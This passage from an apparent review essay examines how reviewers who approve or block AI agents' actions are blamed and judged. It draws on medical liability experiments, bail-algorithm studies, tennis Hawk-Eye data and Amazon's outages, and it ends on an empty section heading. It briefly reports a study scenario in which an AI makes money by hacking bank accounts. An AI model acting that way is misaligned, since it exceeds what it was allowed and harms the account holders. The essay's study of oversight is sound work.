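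This probably reflects resentment of easy money more than doubts about ability, so it has little to do with salaried reviewers. It is more relevant that people who only said they had not used the AI lost more than people whose records showed they had not. A reviewer who claims to have checked a request carefully might face the same suspicion of dishonesty, unless the log also shows the queries they ran.

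### Following and defying a recommendation

Most of these experiments compare people who use AI with people who don't. A reviewer can't choose to work without the agent, because the job is to review its proposals. Two medical studies include the more relevant comparison, between following a machine's advice and going against it.

Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2007), in *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid*, ran four experiments. In the first three, students or patients in a clinic's waiting room read about a physician who diagnosed a possible ankle fracture or blood clot with or without a computer's help. In the fourth, 131 medical students read about a physician who used no aid, followed its recommendation, or defied it by treating the patient more or less aggressively. Participants in all four experiments rated the physician without an aid highest for diagnostic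 ability, and in the fourth this held even against physicians who defied the aid.

Nurek and Kostopoulou (2023), in *How the UK public views the use of diagnostic decision aids*, found that people clearly preferred doctors to follow a diagnostic aid's advice. They asked 730 adults to imagine seeing a doctor about stomach pain. A computer program suggested a test to rule out a serious disease, and the doctor either ordered it or didn't. When the test was non-invasive, people were about 20 points more satisfied on a 100-point scale if the doctor ordered it. After they learned the diagnosis, the gap was about 17 points if the disease was harmless and 31 if it was serious.

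The program always recommended more testing, so the doctor who followed it was also being careful, and satisfaction is not a rating of skill. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears against the idea that overruling a machine looks impressive. The nearest equivalent at an approval gate is a reviewer who approves an action the AI has labelled dangerous. The study suggests this would look bad, especially if the warning proved right. It doesn't test the opposite case, in which a reviewer blocks an action the AI has labelled safe.

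### From sorting images to approving actions

None of these experiments involved an approval gate, and Almog's Upwork task differs from one in ways that affect the result. In the Upwork task, overruling the AI was usually a mistake, because workers' first answers were right only 55% of the time. At an approval gate, reviewers may know things that the agent doesn't, and even random blocking can help when mistakes do serious harm.

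For example, suppose that visibility makes reviewers block a random 14% of the actions they would otherwise approve. If 90% of restarts are sound, and each sound restart saves an hour while each harmful one loses an hour, this blocking wastes 112 hours per 1,000 restarts. If 98% of deletions are sound, and each sound deletion saves an hour while each harmful one loses 99 hours, the same blocking saves 140 hours per 1,000 deletions. It helps because deletions lose an hour on average, so the reviewers should not have been approving them.

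Upwork workers also committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, so evaluators could see each time a worker gave way to the AI. Agreeing with the AI from the start didn't count as relying on it. But at most approval gates, the reviewer sees the proposal first and the log records only the final decision. An evaluator who sees that someone approved 98% of requests can't tell deference from independent agreement, which may make approving less embarrassing than switching was. An organisation would recreate the Upwork conditions quite closely if it asked reviewers to record their own opinion before seeing the AI's risk assessment and let managers see both.

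The direction of the Upwork result fits models in which people overrule the AI to look skilled better than models in which they herd with it. If workers had expected a mistake to hurt them less when the AI made it too, showing their AI use to the specialist should have made them switch to the AI's answer more often. However, the specialist saw only totals and couldn't tell which mistakes a worker had shared with the AI, so workers had little chance to use the AI as an excuse.

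The workers also don't match Weitzner's model exactly. Without help, no worker on Upwork was more accurate than the AI, so unskilled workers had nobody to imitate. Perhaps workers brought a belief from other jobs that capable people don't need much help. Reviewers could keep a similar belief after an agent becomes better than they are at judging routine commands.

On Upwork, wrongly refusing AI advice lowered the accuracy that the specialist saw, yet workers still refused too often. Reviewers whose wrongful blocks stay hidden have even less reason to avoid them. But wrongful approvals can do far more harm than mislabelling a bicycle, and a reviewer who expects to be held responsible for an outage may worry less about seeming unsure.

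## Who is blamed when a human and an AI err together

Every model so far depends on how much reputation a reviewer loses from each kind of mistake, and the worked examples used invented figures. Experiments on blame come closest to measuring these losses. In most of them, members of the public judge a doctor, a bank employee or a driver who worked with an AI before something went wrong. Blame isn't quite the same as lost reputation, because a juror considers whether someone took reasonable care, while an employer considers whether they are good at the job. But a manager who thinks an engineer carelessly approved a harmful command will probably also think less of the engineer's skill.

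### Doctors who follow or reject an AI's advice

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) describes a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital routinely uses an AI, which recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as large. The doctor either accepts the advice or rejects it and gives the other dose. The treatment harms the patient in every version. American adults rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision, so a lower score means more blame.

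In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with American adults, German adults and German physicians. The physicians stand in for the independent medical experts on whom German courts rely heavily. The table gives the average ratings from 1,356 people in the first study and 2,808 in the second.

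| | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advises standard dose, doctor accepts | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| AI advises unusual dose, doctor accepts | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| AI advises unusual dose, doctor rejects | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| AI advises standard dose, doctor rejects | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Each group gave its lowest rating to the doctor who rejected standard advice, though among German adults the two lowest scores are too close to separate. In 2020, doctors scored 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended the dose they gave, whether that dose was standard or unusual. Doctors who gave the standard dose scored only 0.68 points higher than those who gave the unusual one, whether or not they followed the AI.

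By 2023, the AI's support was worth just 0.42 points among American adults. The two surveys worded the question slightly differently, so opinion may have changed less than the figures suggest. Among the German physicians, the AI's support was worth 0.24 points to a doctor who gave the standard dose and 0.76 to one who gave the unusual dose. With only 248 physicians, the difference could be due to chance.

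The most heavily blamed doctor resembles an engineer at an approval gate who refuses a routine restart that the agent recommended, after which the app crashes. But the doctor still gave the patient a drug after rejecting the advice, and everyone could see the result, whereas blocking a command usually has no visible result. These ratings therefore measure blame for an override that visibly goes wrong, not for a wrongful block that stays hidden.

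Missed diagnoses by radiologists are a closer match to wrongful approval. In an experiment led by Michael Bernstein, more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in lawsuits against radiologists who had missed an abnormality (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). In one case, the radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain.

| What jurors learned about the AI | Jurors siding against the radiologist |
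|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors saw how often its all-clears are wrong | 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Contradicting a correct AI raised the radiologist's chance of losing by almost 19 percentage points. Agreeing with a mistaken one lowered it by only about six points compared with working alone, and 2 Minute Medicine, a site that summarises medical research, reports that this difference was not statistically significant. The evidence that disagreeing with the AI increased blame is therefore stronger than the evidence that agreeing with it reduced blame.

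This fits Scharfstein and Stein's herding model better than Weitzner's example, in which a mistake shared with the AI does the most damage. Jurors may have thought a bleed the AI missed was hard for anyone to see. Bernstein suspects people often treat AI as "magic", which would explain why jurors became more lenient once they saw its error rates.

Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the same research group's March 2026 follow-up, which changed how the radiologist worked. In both versions, the AI correctly flagged the scan and the radiologist wrongly overruled it. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports that 106 of 142 jurors (75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's warning. When the radiologist had also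 read the scan beforehand without the AI, 74 of 140 (53%) did.

In this case, the hospital gave the patient a blood thinner after the radiologist ruled out bleeding, so the radiologist's decision was much like approving a dangerous action. The second radiologist in the comparison differed in two ways, looking twice and forming an independent opinion, and either might have impressed jurors.

If the independent opinion is what mattered, organisations could protect reviewers who disagree with the AI by recording their first opinion. But this could also make reviewers more reluctant to change their minds, as with Almog's Upwork workers.

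### How much blame the AI absorbs

A reviewer who approves an agent's mistaken action might hope to share the blame with it. Whether that works depends on whether people treat the agent as a colleague or a tool.

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four experiments with about 1,800 people. The scenarios described a bank employee and a teammate processing loan applications. Something went wrong, such as discrimination against qualified applicants, but it was unclear who had caused it. Participants held the employee more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person, by 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. In one experiment, observers rated the employee's responsibility at 64 with an AI teammate and 55 with a human one. People who imagined being the employee also accepted more responsibility when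 the teammate was an AI.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to autonomy. Participants saw the AI as working within limits that others had set, so they saw the human as the one who could have acted differently. If managers think the same way, following an agent protects a reviewer from blame less than following the human leader does in the herding models. The researchers did not preregister the studies, and all participants judged versions of the same loan-processing story, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other work.

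People blame an AI heavily when it clearly chose the harmful act. In one scenario from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), a user asked an AI to make money, and the AI did so by hacking into bank accounts. Participants rated the AI's blame at 74 and the user's at 50 on a 100-point scale. When the user had explicitly told the AI to hack the accounts, the AI's rating fell to 47 and the user's rose to 87.

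Nobody in these stories approved the AI's plan before it ran. A reviewer who approves a plan falls somewhere between the user who asked only for money and the user who ordered the crime. They didn't invent the harmful step, but an approval log shows they had the chance to stop it. If the request plainly described the hacking, approving it would probably bring blame closer to 87 than to 50. If the harm was buried in an innocent-looking script, the reviewer could more plausibly claim that nobody would have foreseen it.

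Carro and Lagnado also added the AI's developer to the story. Participants then saw the user as less of a cause of the harm, but saw the AI as no less of one. This somewhat supports the idea that blaming a vendor can protect a reviewer, at least when observers have the vendor in mind.

Following an AI's advice seems to shift slightly less responsibility away from the decision-maker than following a person's. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) compared people who made a selfish choice after a human or an AI had recommended it. Observers assigned about two points more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI on the study's scale, but they punished the people advised by a human no less. Punishment matters more to a career than how responsibility is divided, so a difference this small may have no practical effect.

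Experiments on cars also conflict. Awad and colleagues (2020) studied cars in which a person and a machine share control, and found that people reduced the blame they gave the machine when both made a mistake. This resembles a wrongful approval, where the agent proposes something harmful and the reviewer fails to catch it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, contrast this with work by Franklin and colleagues, who found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation they tested. Both results can hold, because judging a human and a machine that failed together is a different task from comparing separate drivers.

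Even when people want to blame the AI, an organisation can't demote it or stop its pay. Nguyen and colleagues tested how people reassign blame when they can't assign it to the AI. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each, drawn from four that included a data loss and a leaked manuscript. The jurors divided the fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. About a third gave the AI some of the fault. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and asked the jurors to divide the fault again without it.

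In 27% to 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation, some of the AI's share of the blame moved to the user or the victim instead of all going to the company. That range is too wide to predict how much blame a reviewer would inherit. But the experiment does suggest that an evaluator who first blames the agent could end up blaming the reviewer, simply because the reviewer is a person the organisation can hold to account.

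### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a similar problem. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest the machine takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

An engineer who receives a vague one-line request and must answer within seconds has little control, and fits Elish's description if managers later blame them for the result. An administrator who had time to query the database but didn't is responsible in a more ordinary sense, although their signature in the log looks the same as the engineer's.

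Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied how people feel when they have less control. 274 participants oversaw a delivery drone through ten emergencies, the last of which always ended in a crash. An AI limited each participant to six, four, two or one of the possible actions. Participants with one action could only take it or reject everything, which resembles the choice between approving and blocking. They felt less responsible for the crash than participants who had two or more actions.

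Participants who were given a single action rejected it in only 22 of 700 decisions. Rejecting it could not save the drone. Real reviewers have a more meaningful choice, because blocking an agent's command usually leaves the system as it was. Faas and colleagues asked participants how responsible they, the AI and its developer were, but didn't ask anyone else to judge the participants. An outside observer might blame a reviewer for not pressing the reject button, and the reviewer could consider that blame unfair.

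The best-known accident of this kind happened in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The car was driving itself, and Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the next year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years' probation.

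The case only partly fits Elish's idea. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that Vasquez had been looking at her phone and failed to watch the road. She could have braked, so she had some control. But the board also criticised how Uber assessed safety risks and supervised its drivers, including its failure to guard against the inattention that automation encourages. Even so, only Vasquez was held criminally responsible.

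Vasquez had to notice a danger unprompted, while a reviewer at an approval gate is asked for a decision. That makes a wrongful approval easier to trace to one decision, and perhaps harder to excuse. Civil liability works differently from criminal charges. Gabison and Xian (2025) explain in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that a company in the United States can be liable for failing to supervise an AI agent with reasonable care, so it might still have to pay for the damage, whatever it decides about the reviewer.

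### Amazon's outages

In Amazon's recent outages, engineers were using AI tools to change live systems, which is closer to the work of approving an AI agent's actions. The company and the press disagree about several important facts.

In December 2025, an interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers their spending. According to Fortune, the Financial Times reported that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, to make changes. In February 2026, Amazon said the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation before acting by default, but that an engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected.

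Futurism's *Internal Saboteur* also repeats a claim by the newspaper's sources that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, contrary to the usual practice. None of these accounts establishes whether the engineer saw and approved the harmful change, or whether the permissions let Kiro proceed without asking. Amazon responded by introducing mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which suggests that it wanted another reviewer.

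More outages hit Amazon's shopping site in March 2026. The Financial Times reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, planned to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). Amazon told Rogelberg that it had no such requirement, and in its own statement called reports of new approval rules for engineers working with AI "false".

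NDTV cites a later Business Insider report, based on internal documents, that Treadwell was introducing "controlled friction" for changes to about 335 important systems. Both could be true if the extra checks covered every change to those systems, with or without AI. The evidence therefore supports the claim that checks were tightened generally, but it doesn't confirm a sign-off rule for AI-assisted work.

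Amazon says only one of the March incidents involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company again called this "user error", but added that the error spread further than its systems should have allowed, and it updated its guidance. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that a document for the meeting about the outages originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, but that someone removed this before the meeting.

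Under the herding models, an outdated wiki should be a good excuse, because it could mislead a skilled engineer as easily as an AI. Yet Amazon's public explanation began with the user. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to prefer "user error" to "AI error" in public, and its managers may have judged the engineers more kindly in private. Amazon's description of the cause fits Elish's account, but the company didn't name the engineers or report any discipline, so its statements don't show that anyone's career suffered.

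Zapier's *45% of execs limit human AI oversight to high-stakes work*, a survey of 518 executives at companies with AI policies, gives a rough idea of how often companies hold staff to account. Of the 38% whose companies had suffered from using AI output without human review, 38% said the company had disciplined an employee or team or held them accountable. That is about 75 executives, or one in seven of those surveyed.

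Zapier's survey is weak evidence that AI failures can hurt employees, and it provides no evidence of how employers treat a reviewer who checked the output and got it wrong. Zapier sells software that includes approval steps, so it benefits from making unreviewed AI look dangerous. The survey answer combines formal discipline with milder forms of accountability and doesn't identify who bore the consequences. Since nobody had reviewed the output, the consequences probably often fell on the person who skipped the check or set up the tool.

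### Wrongful approvals and visible overrides

These sources suggest that wrongly approving an action usually hurts a reviewer more than wrongly blocking one, especially if an AI had warned against the action. The main reason is that people seldom discover wrongful blocks. The radiologist experiment can illustrate this if we use the percentage of jurors who side against someone as a crude measure of the career penalty.

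Suppose a reviewer receives 50 units of blame for wrongly approving an action the AI labelled safe and 75 for wrongly approving one it labelled dangerous, and that the evaluator discovers every wrongful approval. A wrongful block brings 50 units of blame if the evaluator discovers it, which happens one time in ten, so the expected blame is 5 units. Under the earlier formula, a / (a + b), a reviewer who cares only about blame needs to be 91% sure before approving an action labelled safe and 94% sure before approving one labelled dangerous. If the evaluator discovered every wrongful block, those thresholds would fall to 50% and 60%. In this example, whether wrongful blocks are discovered matters far more than how the AI labelled the action.

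Wrongly blocking an action can bring a reviewer more blame than wrongly approving one if the block causes visible harm. If an engineer refuses an agent's recommendation of a routine restart and the app then fails in front of customers, the engineer has rejected standard advice and caused obvious harm, which was the worst-rated combination in the experiments on doctors.

The juror studies also seem to contradict Almog's finding that evaluators give lower scores to people who accept more AI advice. Almog's evaluators saw a record of ordinary work, where relying on the AI could look like a lack of confidence. The jurors already knew that someone had been harmed, so ignoring a correct AI looked careless. A reviewer could face both judgements from the same manager, who might criticize them for deferring to the AI during a quiet quarter, then blame them for the one time they overrode it before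 an outage.

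## Judges and tennis umpires working with algorithms

The blame experiments asked people to imagine a mistake, but studies of criminal courts and professional tennis use records of real decisions by people with reputations to protect. Nobody in these studies approved an AI agent's actions, though a bail judge faces a similar choice. Releasing a defendant is like approving an action, because people notice if it goes wrong, while detaining one is like blocking an action, because nobody learns how the defendant would have behaved.

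### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

In 2011, Kentucky court officers phoned a judge within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail to describe the case. The judge then took a few minutes to decide whether the defendant had to post money to be released. From March of that year, officers scored each defendant from 0 to 24 using a twelve-question checklist about things like missed court dates and pending charges. Scores up to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate risk, and 14 or more high risk. Officers could tell the judge the risk level but did not give the score.

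*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) measures the effect of an algorithm's recommendation separately from that of its prediction, although the two usually arrive together. It uses a Kentucky law that began recommending against money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk in June 2011. The law did not change how defendants were scored, and it made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges could depart from the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

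If recommendations affect judges only by telling them how risky a defendant is, the law should not have changed their decisions, since they already had the risk levels. But if recommendations also protect judges from blame, judges should have set money bail less often for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants and treated high-risk defendants as before.

Albright's model assumes that judges worry only about criticism. Suppose money bail leads to detention half the time, and the judge counts the criticism for each detention as a penalty of 1. If a defendant released without money bail commits a crime or misses court, the penalty is 5. The judge will then set money bail whenever the chance of such misconduct exceeds 0.5/5, or 10%. If the recommendation reduces that penalty from 5 to 3, the threshold rises to about 17%, and defendants whose risk falls between 10% and 17% are released without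 money bail.

Albright first compared how decisions changed for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, who received the new recommendation, and for high-risk defendants, who didn't. The comparison covers about 131,000 cases and leaves out offences for which the same law told police to stop making arrests. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points in the first group, from a base of 31%, which is an increase of about 50%. High-risk defendants saw no similar rise.

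Albright also compares defendants on either side of the boundary between moderate and high risk. Defendants with a score of 13 received the recommendation and those with 14 did not, though they were otherwise much alike. After the law, defendants just below the boundary were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail. Some of that gap had other causes, because the two groups also had different risk labels and defendants who scored 14 more often had a felony conviction. Those differences also existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation, or about 40% of the 16% rate of release without money bail among defendants who scored 14.

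The law also made the risk level a compulsory part of the phone call, so some judges may have been hearing it for the first time. To estimate how often judges had already used the levels, Albright compared cases at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. A low-risk label raised the chance of release without money bail by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the other 20%, Albright estimated the effect of the recommendation itself at 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30–40%.

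The 80% figure is rough because Albright had less than three months of data from before the law. The 30–40% applies only to defendants near the high-risk boundary, while the 50% covers everyone at low or moderate risk, so the difference between them isn't simply the effect of judges newly hearing the risk levels. A separate check supports the main result. Release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%, even among defendants with minor charges and no risk factors, whom any judge would recognise as low risk.

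### Whether the judges wanted cover

Albright interprets the rise as a response to blame, and told McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, that after the law, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". Albright (2024) had earlier called this "reputational cover" in an abstract. The same reasoning implies that defying a recommendation is dangerous. Albright's example is a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal over low bail for a defendant who went on to kill. Critics objected partly because the bail didn't match the risk assessment.

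The study rules out the explanation that judges simply learned more about risk, but it doesn't establish that they were protecting their reputations, because other explanations predict the same rise in leniency. Judges may have felt a duty to do what the legislature asked, or found it easier to accept the recommendation than to give a reason for rejecting it. They may also have been persuaded that the state was willing to accept more risk. Albright cites a model by McLaughlin and Spiess in which a recommendation can change a person's preferences as well as their beliefs.

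The result for the most obviously safe defendants is a little hard to explain by fear of blame. They seldom misbehave, so a judge risks little blame by releasing them and gains little from cover, yet the rise in percentage points was about as large for them as for everyone else. This isn't decisive, because the rise also depends on how many cases were already close to the judge's threshold.

Even with this protection from blame, judges still set money bail in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended against it. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. This is compatible with Albright's finding, because dropping money bail for people who would have paid it does not reduce incarceration.

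Algorithms can also give officials cover for harsh decisions. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) describes criminal court judges who invoked risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions, partly because they faced public scrutiny. Hausman found that the US immigration service's release rate fell by half after it removed recommendations to release detainees, though Albright notes that the underlying predictions changed at the same time.

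The closest equivalent to the Kentucky recommendation at an approval gate is a written company policy that tells reviewers to accept a certain kind of command, so such policies are a possible design tool. An agent's request is a weaker parallel because Kentucky's recommendation came from a legislature with authority over the judges, while a reviewer who approves a harmful command can't claim that the agent had authority over them.

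### Judges facing re-election

The Kentucky law may have reduced the blame for one kind of mistake, while elections increase it. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) examines bail judges who had to win competitive partisan elections. It covers 38,953 bail hearings between November 2016 and July 2019, and compares the 17 of 55 judges who were up for re-election in 2017 with the other 38 in the quarters before and after the vote.

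An algorithm recommended detention in 20% of the cases. Judges usually ignored this advice, and 67% of the defendants it covered were released before their cases ended. Just before the election, judges who were up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but their decisions returned to normal soon afterward. Over the whole period, they were almost indistinguishable from judges who were not up for re-election.

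| | Up for re-election | Not up for re-election |
|---|---|---|
| Released when the algorithm recommended detention | 68% | 67% |
| Released when the algorithm recommended release | 89% | 88% |
| Decisions that overrode the algorithm | 23% | 23% |

The judges' return to normal after the vote is good evidence that the election caused the change. If they had changed because they learned that the algorithm was right about dangerous defendants, they would have had no reason to change back. But the result can't show whether judges wanted the protection of following the algorithm or simply wanted to be strict, because detaining a high-risk defendant achieves both. In Kentucky the two motives conflicted, because the recommended choice was also the one that could go visibly wrong.

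Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, and Angelova and colleagues conclude that this kind of scrutiny won't make judges use algorithms more effectively. The misconduct data may not be precise enough to support that conclusion. Suppose judges cut the share of high-risk defendants they released from 67% to 57%. High-risk defendants make up a fifth of all cases, so judges would detain two more people per 100 cases. If 30% of those extra detainees would have misbehaved, misconduct would fall by only 0.6 points, which would be easy to miss among 17 judges. The other 70% would be detained even though they would not have misbehaved if released.

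Few reviewers of agent actions will face pressure this public. A judge's opponent can put a single bad release in an advertisement, whereas a manager usually reads an approval log in private and also sees the reviewer's routine work. The timing of the effect may carry over to these reviewers better than its size. A database administrator whose promotion comes up in December might block more deletions in November and relax in January, and a manager who looked only at November would misjudge how the administrator normally works.

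### How good judges' overrides are

Whether judges should follow an algorithm more often depends on how good their own judgement is. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang measured this in a large mid-Atlantic city in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), later published in the *Review of Economic Studies*. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, to separate the judge's skill from their strictness. For example, if a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, the algorithm would release the 80 with the lowest risk scores. The better predictor is the one whose 80 cause less trouble.

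To make the comparison, the researchers had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore base their estimate on similar defendants whom lenient judges had released. An organisation that assigned agents' requests to reviewers at random could estimate the quality of blocked actions in much the same way, provided that some reviewers were lenient enough to approve similar actions.

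90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random. The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm also made fairer decisions.

An evaluator would struggle to identify the good judges from their records. The good judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, at similar risk scores and for similar-looking defendants. They also had similar politics and years of experience, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as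 race. Weaker judges also put too much weight on facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address.

The researchers did not test whether weak judges were posturing, as in Weitzner's model, so the result mainly shows that an override rate reveals little about skill. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* similarly found that 15% of judges followed recommendations to release less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. RAND's researchers could not explain half of this variation with anything they knew about the judges.

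Fear of blame may explain one habit of the weaker judges. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained many more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases, but misconduct did not detectably fall. Angelova and colleagues read this as overreaction to a vivid but uninformative event. Albright points out that the judges could also be responding to public scrutiny, which tends to increase after a notorious crime. A reviewer who starts blocking harmless commands the week after a colleague's outage could be doing so for either reason.

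### Tennis umpires overruled in public

Researchers who study bail decisions have to estimate one kind of mistake, but those who study tennis can count both kinds because a camera system called Hawk-Eye records where each ball lands, with an average error of 3.6 mm. In March 2006, tournaments began to let players challenge officials' calls. When a player challenges a call, a large screen shows the crowd where the ball landed, and the system overrules the official if the call was wrong. Hawk-Eye had recorded some tournaments before players could challenge calls, so researchers can compare officials' original calls with and without the threat of public correction.

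David Almog, who ran the Upwork experiment, made this comparison with Gauriot and two other colleagues in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2026). They studied 109 men's matches without challenges and 589 with them. The table gives officials' mistakes, before any correction, per 100 balls landing within 100 mm of a line.

| | Without challenges | With challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Called "in" when the ball was out | 5.6 | 6.2 |
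| Called "out" when the ball was in | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| All mistakes | 13.9 | 12.5 |

After adjusting for differences between the matches, the researchers found that total mistakes fell by 1.1 percentage points, which could be due to chance. An earlier version of the paper, *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (2024), reported a lower overall mistake rate as its main result. The new version's main result is that officials made more of one kind of mistake and fewer of the other. When balls landed out by less than 20 mm, officials mistakenly called them in 8.6 percentage points more often, up from about 25%. When balls landed in by less than 20 mm, officials mistakenly called them out 4.1 points less often.

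The likely reason is what happens after a reversal. If an official calls a ball in and Hawk-Eye shows it was out, the point usually ends there without further argument. A mistaken "out" call, however, has already stopped the rally, so the umpire must decide whether to replay the point or award it. This means judging in front of the crowd whether the other player could have returned the ball, which can start a new argument.

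An equal dislike of all reversals can't explain why officials shifted toward calling balls in. Challenges corrected 34% of mistaken "in" calls but only 22% of mistaken "out" calls, so an official who disliked all reversals equally would have called more balls out. If the wish to avoid reversals explains the shift, a reversed "out" call must have felt at least 1.6 times as bad as a reversed "in" call. How bad a correction felt seems to have mattered more than how likely it was, unlike in the earlier example based on jurors' verdicts, where the chance of discovery mattered far more than the amount of blame.

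Officials' behavior within matches supports this explanation. After Hawk-Eye reversed a call, they shifted their later calls away from that type of mistake, and they shifted further if they had wrongly called a ball out. They also adjusted more after a reversal than after a challenge that proved them right, so they were responding to the correction as well as to the attention a challenge brings.

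The tournaments with and without challenges differed, and when Almog and colleagues looked only at events observed under both systems, the shift was about 30% smaller and no longer statistically clear. Officials may also have learned from the corrections. A leading tennis official told the researchers that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in, and that their formal assessments did not use Hawk-Eye's data for the first couple of years. Embarrassment may therefore have mattered more than career concerns, although good officials earned assignments to the later rounds.

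Scrutiny seems to have helped most when officials had more time to make the call. For shots other than serves, which travel at about 83 km/h on average, the total mistake rate fell by 2.3 percentage points, though this too is only weakly significant. For serves, which average 150 km/h, the rate didn't change, and for serves landing within 20 mm of the line it rose by 7.3 percentage points. Similarly, an administrator who can query the database before answering is better able to respond to scrutiny with care than an engineer who has ten seconds to decide on a restart.

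In 2026, Major League Baseball began letting players appeal an umpire's ball and strike calls to a camera system. In *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.1 million pitches thrown since 2015. The edge of the zone that umpires applied moved towards the machine's zone by more than the earlier trend would predict, but their consistency in applying it largely continued as before. Umpires also adjusted their calls after being overruled, though the adjustment didn't reliably last into the next game. The league also redefined the strike zone that year, so umpires may partly have been following the new rule.

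### The direction of the shift

Under scrutiny, tennis officials became less likely to call balls out, which stops play much as a block stops an agent, while elected judges became more likely to detain defendants. Both groups shifted away from the mistake that would embarrass them more, and neither became clearly more accurate. When a manager starts examining reviewers' decisions, the reviewers will probably shift in a similar way, blocking more if outages cause them more trouble and approving more if complaints about delays do.

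The value of the shift depends on the stakes. Suppose reviewers under scrutiny changed as the tennis officials did, with about 0.6 more wrongful approvals and 2 fewer wrongful blocks per 100 requests. For restarts, where each mistake wastes an hour, this would save about 1.4 hours. For deletions, where a wrongful approval wastes 99 hours, it would lose about 55 hours, even though the reviewers made fewer mistakes in total. Almog and colleagues make a similar calculation for tennis. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the officials' response makes the challenge system worth about 32% more than a forecast that assumes their calls don't change. If an uncorrected "in" mistake is more than about four times as harmful as an uncorrected "out" mistake, the system is worth less than the forecast.

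The roles in tennis are also reversed, because a machine checks the human. AP (2025) reported that an electronic system had replaced Wimbledon's line judges altogether. For a reviewer, the nearest equivalent to Hawk-Eye would be an automatic audit that exposes their mistakes soon after each decision. Officials have little room to dispute Hawk-Eye, but a reviewer could more easily dispute an audit of a deletion, since people may disagree for months about whether anyone needed the records. Almog and colleagues expect their results to apply best where the checking system is highly accurate, because workers can blame a less reliable system when it overrules them.

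## Field studies of managers, analysts, loan officers and auditors

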